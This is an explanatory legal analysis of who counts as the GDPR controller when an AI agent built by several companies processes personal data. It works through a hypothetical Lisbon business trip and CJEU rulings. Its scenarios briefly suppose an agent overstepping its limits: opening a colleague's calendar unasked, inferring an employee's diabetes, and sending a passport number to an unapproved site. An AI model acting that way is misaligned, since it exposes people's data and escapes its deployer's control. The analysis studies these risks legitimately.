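# Who sets the purposes of an AI agent in a layered deployment: the EU data-protection test

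## The controller test and the parties behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and acts through tools to reach a goal that someone gives it. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, process invoices and arrange travel. Most of this work involves information about people, so in the European Union it falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. The GDPR puts its main duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A shop that keeps a customer list is plainly the controller of that list. An agent usually has several parties behind it. One company trained the model, another may have adapted it, a third built the agent software, an organisation put it to work, and a user typed the task. The agent also adopts intermediate aims that none of them wrote down. The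 controller test is used to identify which one or more of these parties decide why and how the data is processed.

### The definitions

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the basic terms. "Personal data" means any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being (the "data subject"). Location data or an online identifier can identify someone, just as a name can, so a seat preference stored next to a staff number is personal data. "Processing" covers any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, consultation, disclosure and erasure, so reading a single calendar entry that contains such data counts.

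The "controller" is the person, company, public authority or other body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A "processor" is a separate person or body that processes the data on the controller's behalf. Two or more controllers that determine purposes and means together are "joint controllers" under Article 26. They must agree openly on how to divide their duties, but individuals may exercise their rights against any of them regardless of that agreement.

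The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues common guidance on the GDPR, describes the purposes of processing as the "why" and the means as the "how". Under its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), a controller must decide both, and a processor can never decide the purpose. A processor may choose practical details like the software, but not the "essential means", such as which data to use and who receives them.

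The definition of personal data was under negotiation in 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, that data should not always count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition, while the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. Under a narrower definition, data-protection law would not cover some of the data that agents handle, so the controller test would not apply to those data.

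### What depends on the label

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to process personal data. These include consent, the performance of a contract and legitimate interests that the individual's own interests do not override. The controller is also responsible for following the principles in Article 5 and must be able to prove that it does. One of these, purpose limitation, allows it to collect data only for specified, explicit purposes and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. When a controller collects data from people, it must tell them who it is, its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will keep the data.

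A processor has fewer duties. It works under a binding contract and only on the controller's documented instructions, and it cannot bring in another processor without the controller's authorisation. Both the controller and the processor must keep the data secure. After a data breach, the processor has to notify the controller, and the controller has to notify the authority, within 72 hours where feasible. If a processor breaks the rules by determining purposes and means itself, it counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10).

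A party's financial liability also depends on its role. For breaches of the basic principles or of individuals' rights, an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failures in security, contracts with processors and similar duties, the ceiling is €10 million or 2%. Anyone who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Where several parties are responsible, each is liable to the injured person for the entire damage, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

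A company that wrongly thinks it is a processor has probably never looked for its own legal basis or told anyone what it was doing, because it assumed its customer was responsible for both.

### Influence in fact

Companies cannot choose their own label as controller or processor. The EDPB calls these "functional concepts", which allocate responsibility according to what each party actually does, and says the outcome "is not negotiable". Sometimes a statute settles the matter. For example, a town council required by law to pay welfare benefits is the controller of the financial details it must collect from applicants to do so. Otherwise, the authority or court looks at all the circumstances to determine who exerts a decisive influence on the purposes and means. A contract is often good evidence of that influence, but a party that in fact decides why and how to process the data is a controller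 even if the contract calls it a processor.

Bargaining power is different from influence in this sense. In an EDPB example, a large cloud storage company offers a standard service on take-it-or-leave-it terms. A business that stores its customers' data there remains the controller because it chose the service for its own ends, and the cloud company is a processor as long as it uses the data for nothing else. For such ready-made services, the provider must give the customer a detailed description, the customer must make the final decision to approve how the data is processed, and the provider may not later change the essential elements of the processing without approval. With an agent, it is much less clear than with storage how well a customer can approve in advance what the service will do.

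The controller label also applies to a specific activity. An email provider is normally the controller of the traffic and billing data it needs to run its service, while the sender is normally the controller of the personal data inside a message. One company can therefore be a controller for some operations and a processor for others, even for the same customer.

Individuals inside an organisation are rarely controllers in their own right. When employees process data as part of the organisation's activities, the EDPB presumes that they do so under the organisation's control. It takes the same view of a marketing department that runs its own campaign with considerable independence. The exception is an employee who takes the data for their own purposes, such as setting up a rival business.

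Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads the test similarly. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation that sets out early thinking and not final guidance, looks for "genuine, real-life influence and control" over purposes and means. It adds that the industry terms "developer" and "deployer" do not map neatly onto controller and processor. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" to assign a separate set of duties, and those terms do not map neatly onto controller and processor either.

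None of this was written with agents in mind. The criteria are essentially those of the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

### How an agent runs, and who supplies the parts

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that distinguish an agent from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without human approval of each one, changes things in other systems (for example, by sending an email or making a payment), and adjusts its plan to the results.

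An AI agent combines a language model, which takes in text and produces text, with ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The model may have had further training for a narrower job. The software sends it standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a description of the available tools, and whatever seems relevant from memory. The model's reply is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search or a database query. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps. If a different company hosts the model, personal data can travel to that company on every turn of the loop.

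Much personal data ends up in an agent's memory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), explains that a language model has no memory of its own, so the surrounding software has to add it. Short-term memory holds the current run. Long-term memory carries facts about the user, past cases and working rules from one session to the next. When people say an agent is "learning", they usually mean this rather than retraining of the model. The logs are a second store, which users seldom see. If an organisation uses one agent for several kinds of work, the model's logs can hold prompts about all of them together.

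An agent can also call other agents, either under a central planner that assigns parts of the task or as equals that exchange messages. The other agents may belong to the same company or to someone else.

Different companies can supply these layers:

| Party | What it supplies | Choices it typically makes |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The trained general-purpose model, often as an online service | Training data, model design, which behaviour to reward in training, what the service logs |
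| Fine-tuner | Further training of an existing model for a narrower use | The extra data and the behaviour it is meant to instil |
| Agent vendor | The software around the model, with its tools, memory and default system prompt | Which tools exist, what memory keeps, when the agent has to stop and ask |
| Deployer | The organisation's own instructions, accounts and data | What work the agent does, which systems it can open, how much it may do without approval |
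| User | The task | The goal, and sometimes the files and tools for reaching it |

The companies behind the tools, such as search engines, airlines and banks, are additional parties. One company can have several of these roles. A model provider that sells its own agent is also the vendor, and a bank that builds an agent for its staff is both vendor and deployer. An organisation can also run every component on its own machines, so that few outsiders handle the data.

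The choices in the upper rows limit those in the lower ones. A deployer that rents a model generally had no say in its training data, and the ICO observes that decisions made during development can partly fix the means of later processing. But a controller determines the purposes of processing as well as the means, and a party can shape nearly everything about how an agent behaves without having its own purpose for opening a particular person's calendar.

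### One business trip

Suppose an employee types a single sentence asking the agent to book her trip to Lisbon for Thursday's client meeting. The AEPD uses a business trip as its own example, and in its version the employee need not ask at all, because the agent notices the trip in her calendar. Her employer has bought the agent from a vendor, which runs it on its own servers and rents the model from a model provider. The run might go like this:

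1. The agent opens the employee's calendar and reads the entry for the meeting, including the names of the client's staff.
2. It sends the entry and her request to the model provider, whose model returns a plan. The provider logs the exchange.
3. It searches its memory and finds her usual seat and the special meal she ordered last time, which could reveal her religion or a medical condition.
4. It fetches a weather forecast and an exchange rate.
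5. It compares flights, sends her name and passport number to an airline, and passes the details of her company card to a payment firm.
6. It messages the hotel's own booking agent about a late arrival and gives her name and flight number.
7. It emails her the itinerary and saves a summary of the trip for next time.

Every step except the fourth involves personal data, and most of them contain more than one processing operation. Six companies have handled the data: the employer, the vendor, the model provider, the airline, the payment firm and the hotel. The client's staff are data subjects too, although they made no request and may never have heard of the vendor.

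To cut through the "technological fog", the AEPD suggests starting the legal analysis by imagining that an office assistant or a hired travel agency did the same work. This helps with most of the list. The employer wanted the trip, so it set the purpose for reading the calendar, and the employee who typed the request acted on its behalf. The airline keeps passenger records for its own reasons, much as the EDPB treats a bank that pays another company's salaries as the controller of its own payment processing. The provider's log is harder to place without knowing why the provider keeps it. The provider is probably a processor if it keeps the log only to deliver the service, and probably a controller if it keeps the log to train its next model.

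The agent might also take a step that nobody asked for or had considered. To save on taxis, it opens a colleague's calendar, finds that he will be in Lisbon on the same day, and sends him the employee's flight times. The EDPB starts its analysis of any operation by asking "why is this processing taking place?" and who decided that it should take place for that purpose. The first question is easy to answer here. The second has several possible answers: the employee set the goal, the employer gave the agent access to everyone's calendar, the vendor built the planning loop, and the provider trained the model that produced the idea. The agent itself is not a candidate, because a controller must be a person or body and software is neither. The AEPD classes agents as means of processing, but it also lists "new purposes" among the things their use may introduce into the processing.

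So the test poses one question, and poses it separately for each operation: which party decided why it took place?

Even a complete set of answers would leave out much of what agents do, because the GDPR covers only personal data. It does not apply to the weather forecast in step four, provided the request contains nothing that links it to the employee. Nannini and colleagues' table of agent types lists the GDPR among the laws triggered by the actions of customer service agents, but not among those for coding agents, which write, run and deploy software. A coding agent could wreck a company's systems while pursuing a goal that nobody set, and there would be no controller under the GDPR if no personal data were involved.

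The law also exempts processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Someone who has an agent plan a family holiday will often fall under that exemption. But its wording covers only the individual, so the vendor and the model provider cannot claim it.

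## Telling a purpose from a means

Before anyone can say which party decided why an agent opened a calendar, they have to know what counts as a "why". An agent supplies many candidates, because it works by breaking a goal into smaller aims. For the Lisbon trip, part of the chain looks like this:

| Aim | Why? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the client's business | To earn money | Meet the client on Thursday |
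| Meet the client on Thursday | To keep the client's business | Get the employee to Lisbon |
| Get the employee to Lisbon | To meet the client | Book a flight that lands in time |
| Book a flight that lands in time | To get her to Lisbon | Find out when and where the meeting starts |
| Find out when and where the meeting starts | To pick the right flight | Read the calendar entry |
| Read the calendar entry | To find out when and where the meeting starts | Send a query to the calendar server |

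Booking the flight is a means of getting her to Lisbon, and it is also the purpose of looking up the meeting time. Every other row in the middle of the table is also both a means and a purpose. The EDPB relies on dictionary definitions, under which a purpose is a result that someone expects and aims for, or that steers their plans, and a means is the way they reach it. Each middle row fits both definitions, so they do not help to separate the two.

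The level at which a purpose is defined matters a good deal. If the purpose is always "to earn money", it covers nearly everything a company does with personal data, and a rule that limits data to their purpose restricts almost nothing. If every tool call has its own purpose, a run of forty calls needs forty legal bases and forty lines in the privacy notice. Nothing in the chain of means and purposes shows which level is right, so the law has to set it.

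### Where the law stops the chain

The level at which a purpose must be described comes from the purpose-limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, which requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) gives the most detailed reading of those words. The Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote under the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept almost the same wording.

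The most helpful requirement for telling a purpose from a means is that a purpose be "specified", or detailed enough for someone to tell which kinds of processing it includes and excludes. "Marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" usually fail this requirement. "Earning money" would also fail, because it excludes nothing. "Arranging employees' business travel" seems about right for the trip agent, since it includes comparing flights and excludes checking whether the employee is at her desk.

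The Working Party also guarded against dividing purposes too finely. It accepted that one "overall purpose" can cover several related operations. For example, an agency can break down the handling of a social benefit claim into verifying the claimant's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records. A first, short notice to the claimant can give only the overall purpose, but the agency still has to do the breakdown because different parts need different safeguards. The law therefore relies on a practical level of detail that lets people check whether each piece of data is necessary, rather than on a natural boundary between purposes and means.

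That level depends on the context. According to the Working Party, a small shop that posts a paper catalogue to its 200 customers needs to explain very little. A large online retailer that uses complex analytics to personalise its offers must describe its purposes much more fully, including how it processes the data and which criteria it uses to profile customers. The statement of purpose must therefore include some of the "how" when people could not otherwise foresee it. An agent with a long-term memory and a dozen tools looks more like the retailer than the shop.

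A purpose is "explicit" when the controller has expressed it clearly enough that its own staff, its processors, the authorities and the people concerned would all understand it the same way. The controller must do this by the time it collects the data. "Legitimate" means lawful in the broad sense, so an employer with a valid legal basis under the GDPR can still have an illegitimate purpose if, for example, that purpose breaches employment or discrimination law.

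An aim that first appears in an agent's plan halfway through a run is a problem because nobody expressed it before the agent collected the data. The step may still have had a purpose, but not just any purpose will do. When the stated purpose is missing or does not match reality, the Article 29 Working Party wanted authorities to reconstruct the actual one from all the facts and what people could reasonably have expected. For an agent, those facts would presumably include its logs, the access it had and the data it left behind.

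PANELFIT's *Determining the Purposes*, part of a set of guidelines from an EU-funded research project, describes a process in which the controller starts with a main purpose and repeatedly adds detail, assessing each version against the data-protection principles, people's expectations and the likely risk. An agent that splits a goal into sub-tasks does something similar, but it refines the plan after processing has begun, and usually nobody assesses the versions.

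### Using the same data for another aim

Data collected for one purpose often turn out to be useful for another. Unless the person consents or a suitable law allows the new use, it has to be compatible with the original purpose, and Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider:

- any link between the original purposes and the new one
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the people concerned and the controller
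- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special categories such as health data
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The Working Party had proposed a similar list of factors in 2013 and urged legislators to adopt it. It pointed out that the rule forbids only incompatible uses, so a new purpose is allowed if it is compatible with the original one. A retailer that delivers a weekly vegetable box can plainly keep using the customer's address for deliveries. If it wants to email her discount vouchers for dairy products, it has to assess that use against the factors. If it secretly gives Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users, the use is almost certainly incompatible.

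Two of the Working Party's workplace examples are closer to the trip agent. In the first, a bus company makes its drivers take a breathalyser test before each shift, then quietly uses the time of the test to check whether they arrived punctually. The Working Party saw strong signs of incompatibility because timekeeping has nothing to do with alcohol, the drivers have no choice about providing the data, and they could face discipline. In the second, a government department keeps employees' security clearance certificates for auditors to check. This later use furthers the original one, since the audit verifies that the department obtained the clearances it needed. That suggests the uses are compatible but does not settle the question.

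The Working Party asked, among other things, whether the original purpose already implied the new use or made it a logical next step. A new use must do more than serve the original goal, although this question resembles asking whether the new aim sits below the old one in the chain. For example, an agent could serve the goal of a trip by reading every traveller's medical file to find the cheapest travel insurance. The sensitivity of the files, the travellers' expectations and the possible consequences for them rule this out. A planning program that looks only for steps towards its goal will not consider these factors unless someone builds them in.

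### Essential means

The EDPB divides the "how" of processing into essential and non-essential means. The essential means include the type of data, how long to keep it, which categories of people it is about and the categories of recipients. The EDPB reserves these choices for controllers because they directly affect whether the processing is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Detailed security measures and the choice of software are non-essential.

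The EDPB illustrates the distinction with an employer and the firms it hires. The employer tells a payroll company whom to pay, how much, by what date and through which bank. It also tells the company how long to store the records and what to send to the tax authority. The payroll company chooses its software and which of its staff get access, so it decides only non-essential means. The bank that makes the payments decides which data it needs and how long to keep them. An accounting firm that audits the employer without detailed instructions also decides what data it needs, about whom and for how long. The EDPB would assess the firm differently if it followed very detailed instructions.

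In these examples, a firm that chooses the essential means also has a purpose of its own, banking in one case and auditing in the other. The examples don't show how to treat an operation where the essential means are chosen without a separate purpose. Agents routinely produce such operations. The software can select whose data to fetch in the middle of a run while the employer's purpose stays the same.

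Some of this delegation is acceptable because the EDPB refers to types and categories. An employer can approve "airlines and hotels" as recipients and let the agent choose which ones to use. But if the agent sends a passport number to a visa-checking website and nobody has approved that kind of recipient, it has gone beyond what it may decide. This can easily happen by accident, because an agent that chooses an outside tool usually also chooses who receives the data.

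### Goal autonomy and solution autonomy

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy, a distinction made for AI agents that they credit to Miehling and colleagues. Goal autonomy is the power to set the goal, and only the human user has it. Solution autonomy is the power to choose how to reach the goal and to change course as new information arrives. The agent has this power, so its actions may surprise the person who set the goal. Their "user" includes the organisation that puts the agent to work, called the deployer here.

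Two solutions to the same goal can process different amounts of personal data, so it is too simple to treat goals as purposes and solutions as means. That division would always leave purposes with humans and make the controller test easy to apply to agents. In an example from the AEPD, a company needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, which would process every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. The AEPD uses the example to illustrate data minimisation, the duty to use no more data than necessary, and notes that the point holds whether a person or an agent does the work.

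Choosing a solution can include choosing whose data to collect, how long to keep them if the agent writes to its own memory, and who receives them if it calls an outside service. An agent that is free to choose any solution can make every choice that the EDPB reserves for controllers.

The distinction correctly describes what happened, since the employee asked for a trip and the agent did not invent that purpose. But it does not draw the line where data-protection law requires, because the law also reserves part of the solution, the essential means, for the controller. Reed and colleagues partly address this problem. They argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that the controller has to impose technical limits so that the agent cannot go beyond what the controller expects. If those limits fix the essential means, the agent is left with a kind of solution autonomy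 that the law can allow.

In another passage of their paper, they discuss agents that can autonomously determine both the purposes and the means of processing, while treating the choice of such an agent as itself a decision about both. This is harder to reconcile with a strict split, because if only humans have goal autonomy, it is unclear how an agent could determine a purpose at all. The likely explanation is that whether something is a purpose or a means depends on the point of view, as in the table above. For the employee, "find out which colleagues will be in Lisbon" is part of the agent's solution, but it is also the goal of the agent's next five tool calls. Anyone who claims that humans keep the goals therefore needs to specify which ones.

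### Four tests for a separate purpose

There are at least four ways to decide when a subgoal has become a purpose in its own right. Two are based on duties in the GDPR, one is partly based on the GDPR, and one has no basis in it.

**The notice test** is whether a privacy notice would need a separate answer to "why?" to cover the step. Under Articles 13 and 14, controllers must tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it, and the AEPD applies that duty to agents. The test is somewhat circular on its own, since another purpose is what creates the duty to give another answer. It works better with the Working Party's standard for specification, which is whether someone who had read only the parent purpose could tell that the step was part of it.

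**The compatibility test** treats a subgoal as a separate purpose if it fails the factors in Article 6(4). These factors are law, but the article uses them to decide whether data may be used for *another* purpose, not whether a purpose is new. Failing the test is some evidence that a subgoal is a separate purpose, but passing is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a new purpose can also pass.

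**The retention test** is whether the data are kept after the task ends. Article 5(1)(e) forbids controllers to keep data in identifiable form for longer than their purposes require. If data remain after the task, either they serve another purpose or the controller is breaking the rule, and the article provides no way to tell which. Forgotten logs, for example, probably serve no purpose. Treating leftover data as a sign of a new purpose is an analytic proposal based on this rule.

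**The cancellation test** is whether the processing would continue if the parent goal were dropped. It has no source in the GDPR and rests on the ordinary idea that a mere means has no point without its goal. The test is attractive because an engineer can try it by cancelling the trip and watching what the system continues to do. But a step that stops as soon as the trip is cancelled can already have done something serious.

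Applied to three steps of the Lisbon trip, with "arranging this trip" as the parent purpose, the tests give these results:

| Step | Notice | Compatibility | Retention | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the calendar entry | The trip explains it | Passes | The data can go after the trip | Stops |
| Inferring a health condition from a meal request | Needs its own answer | Probably fails | Depends on whether the agent saves it | Stops |
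| Keeping a traveller profile | Needs its own answer | Probably passes if used only for travel | Outlives the trip | Continues |

Reading the calendar is a means under all four tests. An employee who asks for a trip to Thursday's meeting expects someone to look up the meeting, and her contacts at the client would hardly be surprised either. This result covers only the entry for that meeting. If the agent loads her whole year, including medical appointments, the purpose is still the trip, but the agent has taken more data than it needs for the trip.

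The answer also changes if nobody asks for the trip. In the AEPD's version, the agent can spot a trip unprompted only by checking the calendar regularly. That monitoring continues whether or not any particular trip happens, so it fails the cancellation test when the parent is the Lisbon trip. It passes when the parent is a standing travel service for employees. The employer would have to describe that service in its notice, because "we book the trips you ask for" does not disclose that software monitors employees' calendars.

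**Inferring a health condition.** Suppose she ordered a diabetic meal last time. Passing the same order to the airline is a means of feeding her on the flight, although the order hints at her health. Concluding that she has diabetes goes further, even if the agent does it for a kind reason, such as finding her a hotel room with a fridge for insulin.

The tests give different results here. The employee would want a separate explanation of why her employer's software had inferred that she was diabetic. The inference is closely linked to the trip, but the compatibility factors also include the nature of the data and the consequences, and an employer that learns about a medical condition might treat her differently. On the other hand, if the agent uses the inference once and discards it, the inference ends with the trip and would not have been made without the trip.

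The Article 29 Working Party discussed a similar case, in which a supermarket searched its loyalty-card records for customers who bought a lot of alcohol or fatty food, then sent them health leaflets. The Working Party observed that the purchase of a single bar of chocolate is not sensitive information but the inferences drawn from the records are, and this counted heavily towards finding the new use incompatible with the original purpose. However, the supermarket's aim had also changed from selling food to promoting public health, so the example does not show how much a sensitive inference matters when the aim stays the same.

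The hotel case is probably better read as a change in the type of data, an essential means that nobody approved, than as a change of purpose. The step fails the compatibility test because of what it could do to her, which is more a reason to forbid it than to call it a new purpose. If the agent saves "diabetic" for later, or someone in personnel reads it, there is also a new purpose.

The label changes little for the employee, because Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI lists unintended use or inference of such data among the new risks of agents. If an organisation cannot find a valid exception, the ICO suggests considering technical limits on what the system can infer or use, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

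**Keeping a traveller profile.** After the trip, the agent stores the employee's seat, meal, passport number and favourite hotel. Under three tests, this serves a separate purpose, making future trips easier. The compatibility test probably allows that new purpose, provided the employer tells employees about it. Travel departments have long kept track of seat preferences, and most employees would expect this. If the employer started using the profile to see who spends too much or stays out late, it would be doing what the bus company did with the breathalyser.

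A purpose such as "future trips" still has to be specific. The AEPD asks controllers to consider whether an agent's memory needs personal data from past cases, and whether they have grounds for using one customer's data when the agent serves another. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* says that keeping large amounts of data "just in case" or to "optimize performance" can conflict with purpose limitation. It also describes a risk of "purpose drift" when one agent serves several activities. For example, an agent that helps write performance reviews could use a profile it built for travel.

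### Purposes broad enough for anything

All four tests compare a step with a parent purpose, so their results depend on how the parent purpose is worded. The profile is a separate purpose if the parent is "arranging this trip", but it looks like a means if the parent is "arranging staff travel". If the parent is "helping staff with their work", the calendar monitoring and perhaps even the health inference also look like means. A purpose that broad also makes the retention and cancellation tests unusable, because the task never ends and nobody ever drops the goal.

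General-purpose agents encourage this kind of wording because they are sold as able to do whatever comes up. The ICO's report warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. Its examples of poor implementation include systems with "no clear purposes" and systems connected to databases that their tasks do not require. The report sets out early thinking under the UK version of the GDPR and, as Inside Privacy notes, is not formal guidance. But the Working Party gave a similar warning in 2013, telling controllers not to use one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to it. The AEPD also says that using an AI agent is not a purpose in itself.

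The ICO's remedy is to define purposes at each stage of the processing. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026), a law firm note, similarly advises organisations to set specific purposes for each activity and not to widen them merely because the system is open-ended. This is sound advice for a fixed sequence such as a payroll run. It is harder to apply to an agent, which works out its stages as it goes, because an employer cannot write a purpose for a stage it does not know about.

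It can still set limits in advance. Lewis Silkin recommends "least privilege", giving the agent access only to the data its defined tasks need and enforcing this through the technical design. The ICO also suggests letting users choose which tools and databases the agent may open, and requiring human approval before it accesses personal information. In the Lisbon example, the employer could limit the agent to the traveller's own calendar, restrict recipients to airlines and hotels, and cap storage at thirty days. These are all essential means. They limit what the agent can do under a vague purpose, although they don't determine why it takes any particular step.

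The employee's instruction may be the most specific statement of purpose in the deployment. An outsider can learn far more about what should and should not happen from "Book my trip to Lisbon for Thursday's client meeting" than from most privacy notices, and the employee types it before the agent opens anything. It is much weaker as an explicit purpose, because the people in the calendar entry never see it.

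## Influence exercised for one's own purposes

A typed instruction is good evidence of a purpose, but a party can be a controller without having written one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, set out its test in paragraph 68 of *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), a case about door-to-door preachers. The test has three parts:

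1. A party "exerts influence over the processing of personal data".
2. It does so "for his own purposes".
3. As a result, it takes part in determining the purposes and means of the processing.

Such a party "may be regarded as a controller", alone or jointly with others.

Neither of the first two parts, influence and a purpose of one's own, is enough alone. The programmers who write payroll software influence how thousands of companies process salary data, but they have no purpose of their own for processing any particular salary. A rival travel agency might have a commercial purpose for using the employee's Lisbon itinerary without having any influence over how that itinerary is processed.

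The third part is harder to define. The words "as a result" suggest that it follows from the first two, and the CJEU has not said what else it might require. In practice, the judges look for something the party did that shaped the processing, such as choosing a setting or assigning a territory. De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021), in *Fashion ID and Decisively Influencing Facebook Plugins*, object that the GDPR's definition refers to a party that "determines" purposes and means, and that "influence" is vaguer and apparently broader.

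The four judgments behind the test all interpret the 1995 directive. The second was about a Facebook fan page. When it came out, Woods (2018) concluded in *Facebook fan pages and EU data protection law* that "controller" in the GDPR should be read in light of it. The EDPB's guidelines on the GDPR draw on that judgment and the two later ones.

### A controller that did not know about the data

In *Google Spain* (C-131/12, 2014), Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing the auction of his property to recover social security debts. Google argued that its software indexed everything on the web without picking out personal data, and that the company did not know about or control such data.

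The CJEU held that Google was a controller because it decided the purposes and means of running a search engine, and therefore of the processing involved (paragraph 33). The definition of a controller is broad to ensure "effective and complete protection of data subjects", and excluding Google because it did not control other people's web pages would defeat that aim (paragraph 34). Its processing was separate from the newspaper's and added to it, since anyone who searched for a name could get a structured overview of that person (paragraphs 35 to 37). Website owners could tell search engines not to index a page, but even if this made them joint controllers, Google would still be responsible (paragraph 40).

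Google was a controller of the data about Mr Costeja because it had decided to run a program that collected whatever it found, even though nobody there had decided to process data about him in particular. A company that runs an AI agent therefore can't avoid being a controller simply by saying that it didn't know which data the agent would pick up. But Google built and operated its search engine itself, so the case doesn't show which company is the controller when several each contribute a part.

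### Audience settings on a fan page

*Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018) involved two possible controllers, Facebook and a German training company that ran a fan page on it. Facebook collected personal data through cookies that it placed on visitors' devices, where they stayed active for two years. The company received only anonymous statistics, through a free tool whose terms it could not negotiate. The data-protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, the ULD, ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither it nor Facebook had warned visitors about the cookies. The company replied that Facebook was the controller, and the German courts agreed.

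The CJEU found that both Facebook and the fan page's administrator were controllers. Panopticon's *The 'Facebook Fan Page' judgment* (2018), a legal blog post, quotes the main steps in the court's reasoning. Merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller, but creating a fan page gives Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on visitors' devices (paragraph 35). The administrator also defines "parameters" that influence the processing. It can use Facebook's filters to set the criteria for the statistics and to designate the categories of people whose data Facebook will use (paragraph 36). It can ask for trends in age, sex, relationships and occupation, and for information about lifestyles and purchases (paragraph 37).

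De Hert and Bouchagiar accept that these settings influence the means but find it unclear how they influence the purposes. Part of the answer is in paragraph 34, quoted in BDK Advokati's *Who controls the data of fan page visitors*. The same processing served two purposes, improving Facebook's advertising system and giving the administrator statistics. The administrator wanted the statistics to promote its courses, so it had its own purpose even though Facebook had designed the whole arrangement.

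The company never saw any personal data, but the directive does not require every joint controller to have access to them (paragraph 38). The CJEU added that the company's responsibility "appears to be even greater" towards visitors without a Facebook account, since merely opening the page started the processing of their data (paragraph 41). The client's staff in the Lisbon example are in a similar position. They have no account with the agent vendor, and the vendor receives their names only because the employer connected the agent to its calendars.

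Woods saw early on that this reasoning might apply to ordinary office software. A business that signs up to Office 365 may accept default settings that allow monitoring of its employees' email, diaries and contacts. She asked whether this would make the employer a joint controller with Microsoft, and left the question open. An employer that connects an agent to the same diaries usually has more settings to choose from, and each one makes its influence easier to prove.

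### Notes that nobody ordered

*Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17) is the closest of the four cases to an AI agent. Members of the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, including names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. They used the notes as a memory aid for later visits, without those people's knowledge or consent (paragraph 15). The community used maps to divide territory among its preachers and kept records of how many publications each one distributed. It had published magazine guidance on taking notes and had once supplied forms for them, but dropped the forms after the Finnish data protection supervisor recommended it (paragraph 16).

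The community said it did not require anyone to take notes and did not know what the notes contained or who had written them (paragraph 17). The preachers decided when to collect data, which data to collect and what to do with the data (paragraph 70). In the EDPB's terms, they chose essential means.

Even so, the CJEU found that the community could be a controller jointly with its preachers. A controller does not have to determine purposes and means through written guidelines or instructions (paragraph 67), and it does not need access to the data (paragraph 69). The preachers' notes helped the community to spread its faith. The community knew "on a general level" that preachers collected data for this purpose, and it organised their work by allocating areas (paragraph 71). The CJEU concluded that the community encouraged the processing (paragraph 72) and took part in determining its purposes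 and means (paragraph 73), but left the Finnish court to verify this against all the facts. According to the legal database Lexploria, that court then quashed the relevant part of a lower court's ruling that had favoured the community.

An organisation that gives an agent a mission, a territory and a general expectation that it will take notes looks a lot like the community. It would find it hard to deny responsibility on the ground that the agent chose what to write down. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the preachers were human beings who could be controllers themselves, and nobody in the case disputed that they were. If an agent's choices shape the processing in the same way, the software cannot be the second controller, so either another party has that role or nobody does.

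The purpose the CJEU relied on was also very broad. A householder could learn almost nothing from "spreading the faith" about which notes a preacher will keep, and the phrase would probably fail the Working Party's standard for a specified purpose. The CJEU therefore seems to accept a vaguer purpose when it identifies a controller than the purpose-limitation principle allows that controller to rely on afterwards. This makes sense, because otherwise a party could avoid being a controller by keeping its aims vague. An employer can therefore be the controller for an agent's step based on a general aim like "arranging business travel", and the step can still be unlawful because no sufficiently specific purpose covers it.

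### The Like button

The CJEU brought these ideas together in *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019), case C-40/17. Fashion ID, an online clothing shop, had put Facebook's Like button on its website. When someone opened the site, their browser requested the button from Facebook's server and sent Facebook their IP address and the browser's technical details, whether or not they had a Facebook account or clicked the button. The shop could not control which data the browser sent or what Facebook did with them (paragraphs 26 and 27). A consumer association sued the shop for passing on the data without getting visitors' consent or properly informing them.

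The shop and the button's provider determined the means jointly (paragraph 79), although the shop's case looked stronger than that of the fan page's administrator because the shop had no filters to adjust. The shop had embedded the button "while fully aware" that it served to collect and transmit visitors' data (paragraph 77). The shop thereby exerted a "decisive influence" over the collection and transmission, which would not have occurred without the button (paragraph 78).

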